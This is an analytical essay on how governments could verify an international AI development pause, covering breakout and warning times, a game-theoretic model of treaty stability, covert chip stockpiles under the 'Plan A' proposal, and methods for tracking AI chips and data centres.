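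Inspections inside China would settle most of the rest, but outsiders have had little success with them. In a letter quoted by the House Select Committee, members of Congress write that Chinese authorities must approve in advance each visit to check that factories use chipmaking tools as promised. Approval can take weeks or months, and security personnel escort the inspectors.

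## Hidden chips and warning time in an AI agreement

A breakout time of 16 days or 13 months is useful mainly when compared with how long other governments would take to notice the violation and stop it. Negotiators chose the JCPOA's one-year standard to give governments time to do both. The comparison would be harder in an AI agreement, because inspectors might not know how many chips a party has.

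### The warning-time condition

Let D be the detection delay, the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know about it. Let L be the response delay, the time they then need to decide what to do and do it. Let T be the time the violator needs to finish. The others can act in time only if

D + L < T

The warning time is T − D, and it has to be longer than L.

The breakout times calculated so far are estimates of T. If China used all of its AI chips for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, T would be about 16 days. Governments would have about nine days to respond if inspectors noticed after a week. If China used only the Horinger site, T would be about 13 months, and governments would have about a year to respond if inspectors noticed after a month.

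L is easy to underestimate because it includes the time governments spend arguing about what the evidence means. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons. The assessment separated the task of collecting information from the tasks of judging whether any cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's board took almost fifteen months to report the case to the Security Council.

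The condition has to hold for both monitored and hidden chips, and it could fail for different reasons in each case. A party has many monitored chips, so it could finish a prohibited run quickly, but inspectors should also notice quickly. It presumably has fewer hidden chips, which makes T longer, but D has no upper limit if nobody else knows the chips exist.

### Catch-up time during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the most complete model of T for an AI agreement. The model is partly a test of Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the United States and China to jointly pause development of more capable AI. In this model, T is the time the country behind would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so it does not depend on a FLOP threshold.

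Suppose that both countries pause while the leader is ahead by a gap G₀ on some scale of capability. The follower then secretly resumes development. It makes progress through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, so a gap of G shrinks by

a + δ × G

a month. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn from the leader, and by the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

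T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

The ratio u compares the two sources of progress at the start. If u is large, the follower has made most of its progress by drawing on the leader, and it takes much longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

Gan takes two judgements from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind, and it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the simple formula, these imply that u is about 3.9, that diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month, and that the follower initially gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured the 80% share.

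The pause stops research on more capable models, but companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast if it started a year later. That halves u, so the simple formula gives 8.2 months instead of 12, and 5.1 after two years. Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up while it catches up, and gives similar results of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

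The capability gap stays the same size throughout, so a government watching only the gap would see no reason to worry. A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. If the follower broke the agreement at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would meet a one-year detection goal but still be more than a month too late.

### Why the model's agreement lasts 18.9 months

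The shrinking window makes cheating more tempting. Gan uses a simple game to work out when the two countries would stop wanting an agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it. These values are in units of national benefit that Gan chose for the example.

Inspectors find a violation at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they find it within T months is 1 − e^(−m × T). A country caught in time ends up in the race, so the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−m × T). A country will comply only if this is no more than 2.5, which requires m × T to be at least 0.383. This means the chance of detection within T months must be at least 32%.

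Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives 6.89 months, the shortest window that monitoring can protect within the limit. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause.

The cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.20 after one year and 1.80 after two. Cooperation is worth 1.5, so at the two-year mark the two governments would rather race than accept that cost, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

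The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never acceptable |
| Responding takes one month instead of no time | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
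| Both countries also do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has half the leader's compute and learns nothing from it | Never acceptable |

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values each country puts on survival and control. Gan also invented the monitoring cost and set the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The fall in catch-up time is better supported, because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that more compute speeds up research.

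Two features of the example affect how much it can show. First, its monitoring is weak. At the minimum level, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, and a government that thought the result might be catastrophic would be unlikely to accept those odds. Reducing the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, more than three times the value of cooperation. Second, Gan treats being overtaken as a lasting loss. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the model's final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, can no longer learn from the leader. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

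The cheating country in the model also secretly runs its whole national programme on a growing stock of compute. A real violator would more likely be limited to the chips that inspectors had missed.

### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of such a project. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the proposal, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. They would let AI advance to the level of top human experts by about 2035 and then pause until 2040.

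*Plan A* assumes that China would try to cheat. In the main scenario, China's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or a quarter of one per cent of the world's some 200 million. *Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, uses a figure just above that range in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where inspectors miss 1.5% of existing chips.

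By the training formula, 500,000 H100s could repeat the training run for GPT-6 Astra in a little over two months. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects a covert project starting from the 2029 frontier to need more than a decade to reach a different target, an AI that could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year until 2029, they would reach about 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and 500,000 H100s would need 23 years to match one of them.

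Plan A expects a covert project to progress slowly, mainly because it assumes that compute drives AI research and that the project would have perhaps a two-hundredth of the compute legal developers spend on research. Because ideas can leak to a covert project while chips can't, the plan gets most of its progress from more compute and tries to hold back better algorithms. It also expects discovery to become more likely over time. In its scenario, lie detectors and better verification make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

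Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about algorithms. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find a far more efficient way to train AI, and limits on large data centres would then achieve little. Plan A would require developers to publish their research, so a covert project could use such a discovery at once. The authors replied that the plan does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another reader thought that about 90% of this progress works only at large scale and so would be of little use to a small project.

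*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from MIRI, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low rate, a project with 1/400 of the world's compute could do after five or six years what all of the world's compute could do at the start. At the high rate, this would take a year and a half. Plan A's decade therefore depends on governments slowing this progress far below its past rate, which would be hard to achieve with a rule about research.

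Some readers thought the concern about covert projects was excessive. One argued that if both governments feared AI enough to sign such a deal, neither would want to risk a secret programme, and spies would probably discover one anyway. A reply in the same discussion was that each side would still gain power from having a slightly stronger AI than the other, however dangerous both thought AI was. The reply seems right to me about the incentives, but it doesn't show that a government would act on them.

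### Breaking out with the monitored chips

Compute growth helps Plan A against hidden chips because it makes any covert project relatively smaller, but it also makes an open violation much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calls the extra chips "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster.

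Under the plan, as Forethought reads it, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. T in the warning-time condition would then be so short that a detection delay of a few days could be too long.

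Plan A would let each side destroy the other's computers by putting American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other country. In theory, this makes L very short. Forethought doubts that a government would act so fast. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between a race and the certain loss of both countries' data centres, and the American developers might already have copied their models elsewhere. Deliberating for even a few days could take too long.

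Forethought leans towards doing the opposite at first, freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, though it concedes that better algorithms would leak to covert projects. Negotiators would have to decide which risk worries them more, since growth in compute gives them an advantage over hidden chips, while better algorithms help the hidden project.

Under Plan A, compute grows by only 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, when the pause happens. At the middle of that range, it doubles every 18 months instead of every six, which would stretch Gan's 18.9 months to something like four or five years, about the length of the pause. But China's compute would also rise from a tenth of America's to more than half, and both countries would have the same published algorithms. In Gan's example, a follower that close behind catches up too quickly for any agreement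 to be acceptable at the assumed monitoring cost.

### What inspectors could count

Inspectors would want an account like the one the IAEA keeps for uranium. The number of hidden chips is

H = chips made − chips found in monitored sites − chips destroyed or worn out

H is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and the account were wrong by 1%, the error would be 2 million, four times the size of Plan A's covert project.

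The first term is the easiest to measure for new chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could follow every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre, because few companies make the processors and memory or package them. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

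Inspectors could also check reported chip production against memory deliveries. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that reports 100,000 finished H100s should have received at least 500,000 stacks. If it received 700,000, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 200,000. The gap could have an innocent cause, such as failed packages, but inspectors would know which plant to investigate.

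Barnett considers it considerably easier to track new production than to find chips already sold, partly because smuggled chips lack formal records. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's database, which links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it covers to the company that owns them. They think that most of the other 4.5 million could be traced with more effort, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may still be unknown. Epoch AI's list of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although it was never meant to be complete.

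Inspectors could also search for the buildings that house the chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. According to the draft, they would likely locate large sites within days or weeks. For smaller clusters, the treaty relies on the host government, which could require owners to report them and could check sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that detection gets much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to a power supply of 10 megawatts. Their figure comes from a single open study of satellite images, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. They would not rule out a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents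 if a party were actively concealing it.

These limits will probably get worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), another MIRI report, notes that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now would hold about 41,000 in three years, and its time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from 11 months to under three months. The report concludes that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards and not rely on finding data centres.

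Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to check what the chips are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Koopmanschap and Barten would combine power readings with cameras, on-site inspectors, devices on the chips and reruns of a sample of the declared work. As a last resort, a party could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would be reliable but would cost the party all the income from those chips.

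Baker (2023) studies fifty years of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and is fairly optimistic that governments would accept such measures. Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. By a rough calculation, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections do. Baker's optimism depends on preparation, above all on developing ways to check chips without exposing the data and models on them. Barnett is more worried about military sites, which may hold AI chips that a government won't declare. A state with no undeclared chips would also have trouble proving that to a rival.

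### Declared capacity and hidden stock

Iran's breakout time was based on its declared centrifuges and uranium, so the possibility of a secret plant limited how far anyone could trust it. Baker found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave the agency more authority to investigate suspicious sites, and Baker knows of no major failure where the stronger system has been in force. Even the secret programmes that the older system missed all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

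For AI, hidden stocks of chips could differ greatly in size even when declared capacity is the same. The table gives the time each hidden stock would need for a training run, assuming 35% utilisation and all the chips working together.

| Possible hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Size above which satellites find most sites | 9 years | 45 years |
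| 100,000 | Largest concealed site that Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 500,000 | Covert project in *AI 2040* | 2 months | 11 months |
| 1 million | Chips unaccounted for worldwide | 33 days | 5 months |

The last row is an upper limit, since those chips belong to many owners and no one party is likely to have them all. The other rows are more realistic. The plausible range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the gap between those figures is more than twice the size of the covert project in *AI 2040*. An inspector who relied on the median could be wrong by more than the entire hidden stock that the agreement was designed to withstand.

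A breakout figure could allow for this by adding an assumed hidden stock to the declared one. For a party whose declared chips were all in monitored sites, only the hidden stock would matter, and the figure would measure the inspectors' uncertainty more than the party's capacity. Negotiators could still use it to see that halving the number of untraced chips would double the breakout time, and weigh that gain against the cost of more inspections.

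Hidden chips would be easier for inspectors to deal with than hidden centrifuges if every new chip went into a monitored site, because the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as the chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so outsiders have become less certain about its stock with every month that inspectors have been away. China makes its own AI chips, so outsiders would also become less certain about its stock unless inspectors could work inside its factories.
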